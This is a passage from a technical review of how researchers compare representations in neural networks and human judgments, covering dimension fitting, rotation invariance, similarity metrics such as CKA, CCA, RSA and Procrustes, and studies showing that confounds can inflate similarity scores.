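The predictions improved quickly at first and levelled off at about 10 to 20 dimensions. With 64 dimensions, R² for animals was 0.64, which is 0.10 below the stricter result for diagonal weights on all 4,096 units. The gap for the other five sets was between 0.01 and 0.06, so "nearly as well" is a fair description for most of the sets, but less so for animals.

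Jha and colleagues conclude that only a small "subset" of the layer's dimensions is useful, but each of their dimensions is a weighted sum of all the units. They have therefore found a useful subspace, which doesn't mean one could keep 10 or 20 units and discard the rest.

A direction that combines many units can predict a property such as size much better than any single unit can. Suppose 100 units each track size plus an unrelated factor, different for each unit, that varies as much as size does. Any one of these units explains half the variance in size, but their average explains 99%, because the unrelated factors mostly cancel.

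This model's fit does not depend on the units' own axes. Rotating the layer by a matrix R changes f to Rf, and replacing B with BRᵀ then gives the same predictions and penalty. Jha and colleagues would therefore have obtained the same R² from a layer whose units had been mixed by a random rotation.

The small number of dimensions is unlikely to result from having only 120 photographs. When Jha and colleagues replaced people's ratings with similarities computed from VGG-19 itself and increased the number of photographs to 1,920, the predictions still levelled off at 10 to 20 dimensions. The small number is therefore at least partly a property of the network, and is only weak evidence that people use so few dimensions. The same method needed many more dimensions to predict the similarity of words from word embeddings.

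### Whether the names of the dimensions survive

The fitted model has a rotation problem of its own. If Q is any rotation of the short lists, then

(QB)ᵀ(QB) = BᵀQᵀQB = BᵀB

and ‖QB‖² = ‖B‖². Replacing B with QB changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the ratings can't favour one over the other. With six dimensions, there are 15 independent angles through which the axes can turn. A name attached to a row of B would therefore describe an accident of the fitting procedure.

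Jha and colleagues noted that the dimensions might overlap, so instead of naming the rows of B, they applied principal component analysis to the short lists and examined the four components with the most variance. For the animals, the first component ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the fourth separated birds from other animals. For the mixed set, the first ran from inanimate objects to dogs and humans. The same distinctions appeared when they repeated the analysis with different photographs held out.

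This step answers the objection about Q. Rotating the lists rotates their principal components with them, so each photograph keeps the same score on each component, apart from a possible change of sign. The names therefore still apply, provided that no two components have equal variance. They are less secure for the vehicles, whose first component accounts for only 12% of the variance across 16 dimensions. Some of the components probably have similar variances, so replacing a few photographs could rotate the axes.

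However, the rule of greatest variance picks out these components, and people's judgments give no reason to prefer that rule. The original four animals vary equally along all axes. Adding a second lion makes overall formidability the first component, with a variance of 1.12, and relative fierceness the second, with 0.80, even though how people judge animals hasn't changed. The names Jha and colleagues give the components are best understood as describing the main ways these photographs differ within the fitted subspace.

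Another rule gives different dimensions from the same ratings. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* approximates the animal ratings, S, without a network, as XXᵀ, where no entry of X may be negative. Its dimensions pick out groups such as birds and insects, whereas a principal component runs between two extremes. The dimensions were fairly stable, with an average reliability above 0.82 across 30 runs on every data set. Different runs can still produce different solutions that fit about equally well, so the procedure keeps the most typical one.

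### Rotating a model onto human axes

Another approach is to start with the human axes and look for matching directions in the model. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that accept both images and text to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs. They used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated the map and rescaled its axes to match a map based on human ratings as closely as possible. Seven of the eight human dimensions correspond to properties that people had rated separately, such as lightness and grain size.

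After the rotation, the dimensions from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, had an average correlation of 0.75 with the human ones. The correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for the hue dimension that runs from red to green. When Sanders and colleagues gave the model's map ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The ratings contained the information about hue, but the eight-dimensional map had lost much of it.

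A rotation in eight dimensions has only 28 adjustable angles, too few to produce such high correlations by chance across 360 rocks. The results are therefore good evidence that the model's ratings contain a direction for most of the human dimensions. They are not evidence about the model's own axes, because the method would give the same result whatever the map's starting orientation. The results also cover only the ratings the model gives, and its hidden units could be organised differently.

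Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people sorted rocks into ten geological categories. In the simpler version of their test, the map from GPT-4o predicted people's choices better than the map from human ratings. That version uses straight-line distances with equal weight on every axis, and rotating a map doesn't change those distances. The result therefore supports a match in overall similarity but adds no evidence about individual dimensions. The human map may have done worse because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings.

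### Matching dimensions and matching similarities

A model can use the same dimensions as people without matching their similarity judgments, and vice versa. Suppose one person gives size a weight of 4 and fierceness a weight of 1, and another person does the reverse. They use the same dimensions, but their similarities for the six pairs of animals have a correlation of only 0.30. Rotating the animals' coordinates by 45° leaves the similarities unchanged, but size then has a correlation of 0.71 with the closest rotated unit.

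Applying the same method to people and networks lets researchers compare their dimensions without assuming that either has the right axes. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* did this with odd-one-out choices. It used the 4.7 million published choices from people and simulated 20 million for the image classifier VGG-16. For each simulated choice, it paired the two of three images with the largest inner product in a late layer, leaving the third as the odd one out. Fitting sparse, non-negative dimensions to each set of choices gave 68 for people and 70 for the network.

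The network's overall similarities had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached about 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily from there. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to reach 95% of the explained variance, so the moderate overall match did not come from just a few good pairs. People's dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while the network's more often concerned how they look. Even closely matched dimensions could differ in meaning. For example, some animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high.

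In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two models that are now outdated. ChatGPT-3.5 judged written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 judged photographs. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and kept 66 dimensions per model to match the number in the human list.

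A model dimension counted as strongly related to a human one if their correlation was above 0.4. By this standard, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart. With a looser cutoff of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions. These cutoffs are too low to establish one-to-one matches. Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share 16% of their variance, and size and overall formidability, which are different properties, have a correlation of 0.71.

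Du and colleagues describe several cases where the models' dimensions do not match people's one-to-one. Gemini had separate dimensions for containers and for fluids, where people had one for fluids. It also merged "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one dimension for insects. Neither model had a dimension for red or black.

They also found that a model's similarities depend on how researchers measure them. They asked Qwen2-VL, an openly available model, to make choices about 48 objects, and separately computed similarities from the activations of its image-processing layers. The two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.38. The similarities from the model's choices correlated at 0.70 with people's, and those from its activations at 0.42. Dimensions that account for a model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the features in a particular hidden layer.

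The human dimensions are themselves ambiguous. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the 66 human dimensions to align multimodal models with people, and many of the labels in its appendix join two properties, such as "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated". A model dimension that tracked only the colour brown could correlate well with the first of these. Using the 66 dimensions as the target also assumes that they are the right ones, although the earlier list of 49 predicts people's choices about equally well.

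### Dimensions that recur across models

A larger study compared models with each other before comparing them with people. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used 50 non-negative dimensions to describe the similarities between images in each of 162 image networks. The study scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. The similarities were based on distances, so rotating a network's units would not have changed the dimensions.

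Raters found no clear theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. The recurring dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better. Mahner and colleagues split each network's dimensions into two halves, and the half that recurred more predicted 42% of choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Both halves did far worse than dimensions fitted to human choices, which predict 64%, but the network dimensions had no such fitting and each test used only 25 of them.

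Yet the recurring dimensions contributed no more than the others to a network's own similarity matrix (the correlation between recurrence and contribution was 0.01). Comparing whole similarity matrices therefore gives as much weight to dimensions peculiar to one network as to those that networks share and people can interpret. A network could have many human-like dimensions and still get a mediocre score for overall similarity.

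Researchers can also change the network itself instead of fitting weights to a finished one. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) reports that adding human knowledge to image networks made them more consistent with people's judgments and improved their performance on a range of other tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of data. Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks trained this way on human similarity judgments. In eight, the dimensions became more like those of other networks, and the networks became better at predicting human choices.

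This is some of the best evidence that human judgments can shape a network's dimensions as well as reveal them, but it doesn't show that individual units come to match psychological features. If training rewards only the similarities between images, every rotation of the trained layer scores equally well. Any tendency for features to align with individual units would have to come from something else, such as an activation function or the optimiser.

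## What each similarity metric counts as the same representation

Choosing a similarity metric means deciding which differences between two representations to ignore. The changes a metric ignores are its invariance. Some metrics ignore rotations, so they can give a perfect score to two layers that have no matching units. Others lower the score whenever units fail to match. Philosophers were already debating a version of this choice in the 1990s.

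### Whether two spaces need the same dimensions

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, and that concepts in nearby positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this works only within a single space. To compare your concept of a dog with mine, we would need to know that our spaces are the same, which they said requires "the identity of their dimensions". But deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing is the problem of sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

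This condition resembles the one-to-one assumption. Two layers would fail it if one had units for size and fierceness and the other had units for overall formidability and relative fierceness, even though each layer is a rotation of the other.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions need not match. Their method measures the straight-line distance between every pair of stimuli in each network's hidden layer, then correlates the two lists of distances. The layers can have different numbers of units, and the method doesn't require knowing what any unit stands for. Rotating a layer's activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score.

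Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They trained five networks, each with three hidden units, on each of four encodings of the samples, and likened the encodings to the senses of different species. Three encodings described the light from each sample, as decimals, as binary numbers or as bell-shaped patterns of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

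Networks that shared an encoding had correlations above 0.87, and correlations across the three encodings of light were still above 0.8. This agreement is less surprising because the encodings were already similar before training. Distances in the decimal and bell-shaped encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The rise from 0.6 to above 0.8 is better evidence that learning the same task made the networks more alike.

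In a second experiment, networks with between three and ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with others that used the same encoding. But the correlation between networks that learned from light measurements and networks that learned from list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was probably the cause. Still, networks trained to give the same colour names didn't necessarily arrange the colours in the same way.

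Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999) disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. They argued that the dimensions of a hidden layer are units, whereas the dimensions in a theory of meaning are properties that a thinker attributes to things. A method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes would therefore need a further argument to show that it also matches meanings.

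In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, my space has dimensions for hardness, colour and weight, and yours has these three plus one for how animate things are. We agree about rocks on the shared dimensions, but you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that our concepts of a rock are similar, even though your space includes every dimension of mine.

The example is a stronger objection to Churchland's idea of fitting one space inside another than to correlating distances. The extra dimension would change the distance between rocks and turtles, so the correlation could reveal the disagreement if the stimuli included both. Even so, distances between a limited set of stimuli don't show what a layer represents. If weight rises in proportion to size among the animals in a study, a layer that codes size and a layer that codes weight can have identical distances.

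Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, takes a position between the two sides. Shea argues that the objection wrongly treats each hidden unit as a dimension of meaning, and that meanings should be assigned to clusters of points instead. Networks with different numbers of units can then have clusters with the same meanings. If two networks form clusters and give the same outputs for the same samples, Shea regards a matching arrangement of clusters as sufficient for the same content. A matching arrangement isn't necessary, because networks could have the same clusters arranged differently and get a low similarity score.

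Correlating distances therefore makes it possible to compare networks without meeting Fodor and Lepore's condition. The method doesn't require matching the networks' dimensions, and a high correlation is not evidence that the dimensions match. Fodor and Lepore also stressed that things are always similar in some respect, and each metric now in use measures similarity in a different respect.

### The formulas and what they ignore

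Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two networks for the same stimuli, with each unit's average subtracted. As before, ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compared several of the metrics below, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) analysed others as distances.

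**Linear regression** predicts each unit in X from a weighted sum of the units in Y. Its score is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

The minimum is over all tables of weights B. Recombining the units in Y with any invertible matrix doesn't change the score, because B can undo it. Recombining the units in X can change the score, unless the recombination is a rotation or an overall change of scale. The score also depends on which layer is used to predict the other. For the four animals, a layer with units for size and fierceness perfectly predicts a layer with only a size unit, but the size unit explains only half the variance in the two-unit layer.

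**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** treats both networks alike. It finds a weighted sum in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the sums it has already chosen, and continues until it runs out of dimensions in the smaller layer. If that layer has p units, the usual score is the average correlation:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

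Nielsen and colleagues compared students with their teacher using the mean correlation. This score stays the same under any invertible recombination of either layer.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** makes a table of dissimilarities between stimuli for each network and compares the two tables, usually by rank correlation:

RSA = rank correlation of dᵢⱼ(X) with dᵢⱼ(Y)

Here dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of stimuli i and j. If it is straight-line distance, RSA ignores rotation and overall scale, as Laakso and Cottrell's method does. Other measures can change what RSA ignores. For example, correlating two stimuli's activation patterns subtracts each pattern's average over the units, which a rotation can change.

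**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares two similarity matrices. In its common linear form, the score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX compares one unit from each network by multiplying their activations for each stimulus and adding the products. The sum of the squared entries equals the inner product of the two similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Rotating either network's activations leaves both matrices unchanged, so it doesn't change CKA. The denominator of CKA removes the effect of overall scale.

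**Procrustes distance** rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

d = min ‖X − YQ‖

The minimum is over all rotations Q. Doubling every activation in one network changes this distance. An alternative version measures the angle between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, and ignores scale:

θ = min arccos(⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖))

Here ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

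**Unit matching** allows only renumbering. It replaces Q with a permutation matrix P, which reorders the units:

d = min ‖X − YP‖

Another version pairs the units so that their average correlation is as high as possible. Renumbering the units doesn't change this score, and neither does multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Godfrey and colleagues showed that these are the changes a ReLU layer permits.

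| Metric | Recombinations it ignores | Overall scale |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of X on Y | Any invertible one of Y, rotations of X | Ignored |
| CCA | Any invertible one of either layer | Ignored |
| RSA with straight-line distances | Rotations | Ignored |
| CKA | Rotations | Ignored |
| Procrustes distance | Rotations | Counted |
| Procrustes angle | Rotations | Ignored |
| Unit-matching distance | Renumbering | Counted |
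| Unit-matching correlation | Renumbering, positive rescaling of each unit | Ignored |

### Scoring the four animals

With each unit's average subtracted, the original layer's activations for the cow, weasel, lion and mouse are (1, −1, 1, −1) for size and (−1, 1, 1, −1) for fierceness. The rotated layer has (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) for overall formidability and (−1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) for relative fierceness. The summed layer keeps the size unit and has (0, 0, 2, −2) for size plus fierceness.

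The CKA calculation for the original and rotated layers starts by multiplying each original unit by each rotated unit, animal by animal, and adding the results. Size and formidability give 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, and size and relative fierceness give −2.83. Fierceness gives 2.83 with each of the two rotated units. The square of each total is 8, so the four squares add up to 32, the numerator of CKA. Within each layer, the same calculation gives 4 for a unit with itself and 0 for the two units together, so ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √(16 + 16) = √32. CKA is therefore 32 / (√32 × √32) = 1.

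The same products give the correlations between units. Each unit's squared activations add up to 4, so every correlation is 2.83/4 = 0.71 or −2.83/4 = −0.71, and so the mean absolute correlation is 0.71 however we pair the units.

For the summed layer, the products are 4 for size with size, 4 for size with the sum, 0 for fierceness with size and 4 for fierceness with the sum. Their squares add up to 48. The summed layer's own table has entries of 4, 4, 4 and 8, so ‖YᵀY‖ = √(16 + 16 + 16 + 64) = √112. CKA is 48 / (√32 × √112) = 0.80. Regression fits perfectly, because the layer still contains size, and fierceness is the sum minus size.

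| Score against the original layer | Rotated layer | Summed layer |
|---|---|---|
| Regression R² (either direction) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of distances | 1 | 0.44 |
| RSA (rank correlation of distances) | 1 | 0.22 |
| Procrustes angle | 0° | 24° |
| Best mean correlation between matched units | 0.71 | 0.85 |

CKA ranks the rotated layer as closer to the original, while unit matching ranks the summed layer as closer. CKA compares the similarities between animals, which the rotation preserves and the sum distorts. Unit matching compares what individual units encode, and the summed layer still has its size unit. Only the last row of the table is direct evidence about whether units match one-to-one.

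Metrics with the same invariance count the same layers as identical, but they score the other layers differently. CKA, RSA and the correlation of distances are all unaffected by rotation and scale, but their scores for the summed layer are 0.80, 0.22 and 0.44. The rank correlation is especially sensitive to small changes because there are only six pairs of animals and many of the distances are tied.

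### Whether to ignore every invertible recombination

The usual argument for CCA or regression is that the next layer can undo any invertible recombination, so a good metric should ignore it. The argument is strongest for final layers. By Roeder and colleagues' theorem, two networks that give the same probabilities can have final layers that differ in exactly this way. A metric that rated those layers as different would be measuring something that never affects the networks' outputs.

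Nielsen and colleagues show that two networks can have a perfect mean CCA score and still give different answers. For example, suppose two networks have the same final-layer activations, but one has output weights twice as large. CCA gives a score of 1 for both the activations and the weights, yet the network with larger weights gives more confident answers.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure. It uses the output weights to calculate which recombination should relate the two layers, applies that recombination, and measures how far apart the activations still are. This distance is zero only if the networks give the same probabilities. In one experiment, student networks learned to copy a teacher's raw scores for photographs in 100 categories. Their mean CCA with the teacher was almost the same whether they were trained on absolute errors (0.77) or squared errors (0.76).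 On the stricter measure, the distance was 4.56 with absolute errors and 0.66 with squared errors.

The main objection to ignoring every invertible recombination is that the metric can't tell most representations apart when there are too few stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, any metric with this invariance gives the same score to almost every representation. For example, suppose a researcher records only the cow at (2, 0) and the lion at (2, 2). One invertible matrix moves these points to (5, 1) and (3, 7), and others move them to almost any other pair, so the metric gives all these pairs the same score.

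In the VGG-19 layer that Jha and colleagues studied, the units far outnumber the photographs in each set, so regression could fit the activations perfectly even from as many columns of random numbers as there are units. Testing on new photographs would expose the false fit, so the objection mainly applies to scores computed on the same stimuli used for fitting. But Williams and colleagues found that metrics ignoring more kinds of change need more stimuli to give stable results, so the practical problem doesn't disappear as soon as the stimuli outnumber the units.

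Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative variance along different directions is informative. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, so stretching one direction changes how the later layers learn. Separately trained networks also tend to have similar high-variance directions. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, whereas CCA weights all directions equally. The summed layer scored below 1 on CKA because it varies about seven times as much along its main direction as along the other, while the original layer varies equally along both.

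The same reasoning supports ignoring rotation, because rotating a layer doesn't affect plain gradient descent from suitably random starting weights. The reasoning is less convincing for the many optimisers whose results depend on the choice of axes.

To test the metrics, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one in the same position.

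| Metric | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA's numerator alone | 22.2% |
| CCA, averaging squared correlations | 10.6% |
| CCA, averaging correlations | 1.4% |

The low score for the numerator alone shows that removing overall scale was important to CKA's success. CKA's high score is good evidence that it picks up something consistent across these networks, but it doesn't establish CKA as the correct metric in general, because the test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most alike. In transformers, every metric did reasonably well, and a version of CCA was among the best.

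Williams and colleagues describe a family of metrics that ranges from ignoring only rotations to ignoring all invertible recombinations. Each metric evens out the variance across directions to a chosen degree, then finds the best rotation. With no evening out, the result is the Procrustes angle. With complete evening out, layers that are invertible recombinations of each other differ only by a rotation, so the metric counts them as the same. Settings in between reduce the influence of high-variance directions without removing it.

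In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that no single set of allowed changes is right for every purpose, and that researchers should state which changes they allow and choose them to suit the application. They measure how well one layer can reconstruct another under a given set of changes, and take the lower of the scores for the two directions. Allowing more changes can never lower this score. In 12,459 comparisons between layers, unrestricted linear maps with added constants always gave the highest similarity, followed by rotation with scaling, then rotation alone. For networks without convolutional layers, CKA and RSA closely tracked the score that allows rotation and scaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91).

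### Scores that behave like distances

Researchers often want to do more than compare two networks, such as sort hundreds of them into groups or draw a map of them. Many methods for this assume the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between networks A and C is no greater than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Without it, A and C can both be close to B but far from each other.

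A dissimilarity computed as 1 minus a similarity score can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose three representations point in directions of 0°, 30° and 60°, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. The dissimilarity between neighbours is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, but between the two ends it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost twice the sum of the two steps. Using the angles themselves as distances avoids this, because 30° + 30° = 60°.

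Williams and colleagues prove that the difference left between two representations after the best alignment is a proper distance if every allowed change preserves lengths and can be reversed by an allowed change, and if applying two in succession also gives an allowed change. Rotations and permutations meet these conditions. Other invertible recombinations don't preserve lengths, so metrics that ignore them must first equalize the variance across directions.

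Violations of the triangle inequality also occur in practice. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain, measuring dissimilarity as one minus a regularised average canonical correlation. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 were involved in at least one violation, compared with 14 under ordinary RSA. For the first layer of a large collection of image networks, the canonical-correlation measure produced violations for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs. Replacing this measure with the corresponding angle also changed how a standard method grouped the brain regions.

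A proper distance makes such analyses more reliable, but researchers still have to decide which differences matter. Procrustes distance and unit-matching distance both satisfy the triangle inequality, but only Procrustes distance is zero between the original layer and the rotated one.

For convolutional layers, one must also choose whether to treat every channel at every position in the image as a separate unit, or to treat each channel as one unit and keep the positions fixed. A metric that ignores rotations of all the separate units also ignores any scrambling of the positions. Williams and colleagues recommend ignoring only rotations between channels, so that two layers with different spatial patterns count as different.

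### Matching units in networks of different sizes

One-to-one matching requires both layers to have the same number of units. A simple alternative is to match each unit in one network with its most similar unit in the other, and let several units share a partner. But this favours large networks. Suppose one network has only a size unit, another has only a fierceness unit, and a third has both. Each small network gets a perfect score against the large one, even though the two small networks' units have a correlation of 0 across the four animals.

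Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed a method that avoids this. It gives each network a total weight of 1, shared equally among its units, and spreads each unit's weight over units in the other network. The score is

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one network and unit j in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that links them. If the networks have N and M units, the weights from each unit in the first must add up to 1/N, and the weights to each unit in the second must add up to 1/M. The network with only a size unit must therefore put half its weight on the larger network's size unit and half on the fierceness unit. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

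When the networks have the same number of units, this score equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. The corresponding distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Kapoor and colleagues' partial matching, described earlier, relaxes the method further by leaving some units unmatched.

The argument for counting rotations as differences is that activation functions act on individual units, and units can track recognisable things. Khosla and Williams give the example of AlexNet's first layer, where many of the 64 filters detect edges. After a random rotation, the edge detectors largely disappear. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance treat the sums entering the activation functions as the same before and after the rotation, while soft matching treats them as different.

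To test whether units also match in deeper layers, researchers compared pairs of image classifiers while gradually rotating the activations of one. If its axes were arbitrary, rotating them should not systematically change the matching score. The score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell when the networks had different architectures or were trained on different image collections. This supports the earlier evidence that separately trained networks share some of their axes, but a score above chance doesn't mean that most units have a close match.

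Khosla and Williams then compared four image networks with brain scans from people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. Linear regression ranked the networks similarly for all three visual pathways. Under soft matching, convolutional networks matched the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with object recognition, better than transformers did. All four networks had learned to classify objects, and under soft matching they all matched this pathway better than they matched the other two.

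They see the fit with existing theories of the brain as favouring the stricter metric. The fit is encouraging, but each voxel in a brain scan combines the activity of a great many neurons. Even a close match between a unit and a voxel would therefore not show that any neuron responds as the unit does, or that people use the property the unit tracks.

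## What a high similarity score does and does not show

Most similarity metrics compare only how the stimuli relate to one another within each system, and different features can produce the same relations. A high score therefore does not establish that two systems respond to the same features of their inputs, though researchers often read it as evidence that they do. Two systems can also perform a task equally well and still get a low score.

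### Different features with the same geometry

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues tested whether a high similarity score shows that two systems use the same features. They used systems whose features they already knew. In the simplest case, each stimulus is a point with two coordinates. One system measures similarity by the distance between points, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin. Birds and bicycles form clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.25, so both systems separate the clusters, and their similarity matrices correlate strongly.

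Dogs and aeroplanes form clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the second system no longer separates them and the correlation is low. The two comparisons use the same systems and differ only in their stimuli.

Two systems that respond to different properties can get a high similarity score if those properties are confounded, so that stimuli alike in one are also alike in the other. For example, a network that responds to shininess could match a network that responds to shape if the stimuli are balloons, light bulbs and dogs. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both shininess and shape, and dogs differ from them in both.

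Dujmović and colleagues then built a confound of this kind into photographs, using a single pixel:

1. They took VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, such as ships and dogs.
2. They recorded its last convolutional layer for 100 test images per category. The dissimilarity of two images was 1 minus the correlation between their activation patterns, and the median for each pair of categories gave a ten-by-ten table.
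3. They searched for ten pixel positions, one per category, whose distances from each other matched this table. They started from random layouts, kept those with a rank correlation above 0.70, and adjusted them until the correlation passed 0.90.
4. They marked every image with its category's pixel and trained new copies of the network on the marked images. Other copies learned from layouts that were unrelated to the table or negatively correlated with it. Each of the three conditions used ten layouts.
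5. They computed RSA scores between these networks and the ordinary one, using the five most typical images from each category.

The ordinary network did not use the pixel and was equally accurate with and without it. The other networks classified images with the pixel perfectly but performed near chance on images without it, so they relied almost entirely on the pixel.

On marked images, the networks with the matching layout still had RSA scores near the ceiling, about as high as the scores between two ordinary networks. Networks with unrelated layouts scored much lower, and those with negatively correlated layouts scored lowest. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the study, reports that these differences were reliable (every p < 0.001). On unmarked images, all three kinds of network had low scores that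 did not differ reliably (every p > 0.95).

A network that can't recognise a ship without its pixel can therefore look almost identical to one that can. But the researchers searched for a layout that would produce this match, so the simulation shows that such matches are possible but does not measure how common they are.

### Confounds in brain comparisons

Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. They used 3,200 images in eight categories and replaced the pixel with a white five-by-five-pixel patch. Networks that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as an ordinary network did (p = 0.38 for the difference). However, the monkeys had seen the images without patches. In a real confound, the monkeys and the networks would both see images containing both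 properties, so this result is better evidence about the metric than about earlier brain studies.

The last simulation is more realistic because it did not tune the layout to brain data. The images showed human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand so that related categories had nearby pixels, with faces close to other faces and living things far from objects. Networks that relied on these pixels did not differ significantly from an ordinary network in how well they matched human IT cortex (p = 0.65), and random placements did worse. Texture, colour and shape plausibly follow the same hierarchy in many image collections, so any of them could produce a similar match. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the scores are equal, and matching an ordinary network is a modest result if that network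 itself matches the brain poorly.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can't show whether confounds explain published similarity scores. A shorter version of the work, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the image datasets researchers use probably contain confounds.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested whether image backgrounds affect results on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks as models of object recognition. Brain-Score uses linear regression to predict recordings from macaque IT cortex. One of its data sets shows objects on random backgrounds, so Malhotra and Bowers could give a network the same object in the same pose as the monkey had seen, but on a different background. They tested four networks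 on 168 pairs of images held out of the regression. The share of variance explained fell by more than half when the backgrounds did not match.

The original predictions were still valid. If the recorded neurons respond to backgrounds and the network encodes backgrounds, the two share that information. But the whole score doesn't measure how similarly they recognise objects, because part of it may come from backgrounds. The remaining score may have the same problem, because swapping the background leaves the object's texture in place, and many image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape.

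Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would reject the distinction between sharing a geometry and sharing a representation. They take a holistic view, on which a state's meaning consists in its relations to other states, so two systems with the same similarities among their states represent the stimuli alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even a holist should worry about similarity scores that change so much with the choice of stimuli. Psychologists usually want to know whether people recognise an object by its shape or its shininess, and accepting the holistic view means giving up that question.

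### Equivalent codes with different scores

Low scores can also be misleading. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) studied stimuli with no natural starting point, such as directions around a circle. Their simplest model has four ReLU units with preferred directions 90° apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The first unit's preferred direction, φ, is arbitrary.

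| Stimulus | Units at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Units at 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

A weighted sum of the units recovers the stimulus exactly in both versions. Subtracting the activations of two opposite units gives the stimulus's position along their shared axis, and the two pairs cover both dimensions. But the inner product between neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 in the first version and 0.5 in the second. The first version therefore represents all four directions as equally different from one another, while the second represents neighbours as more alike than opposites. For these four stimuli, CKA between the two versions is 0.82.

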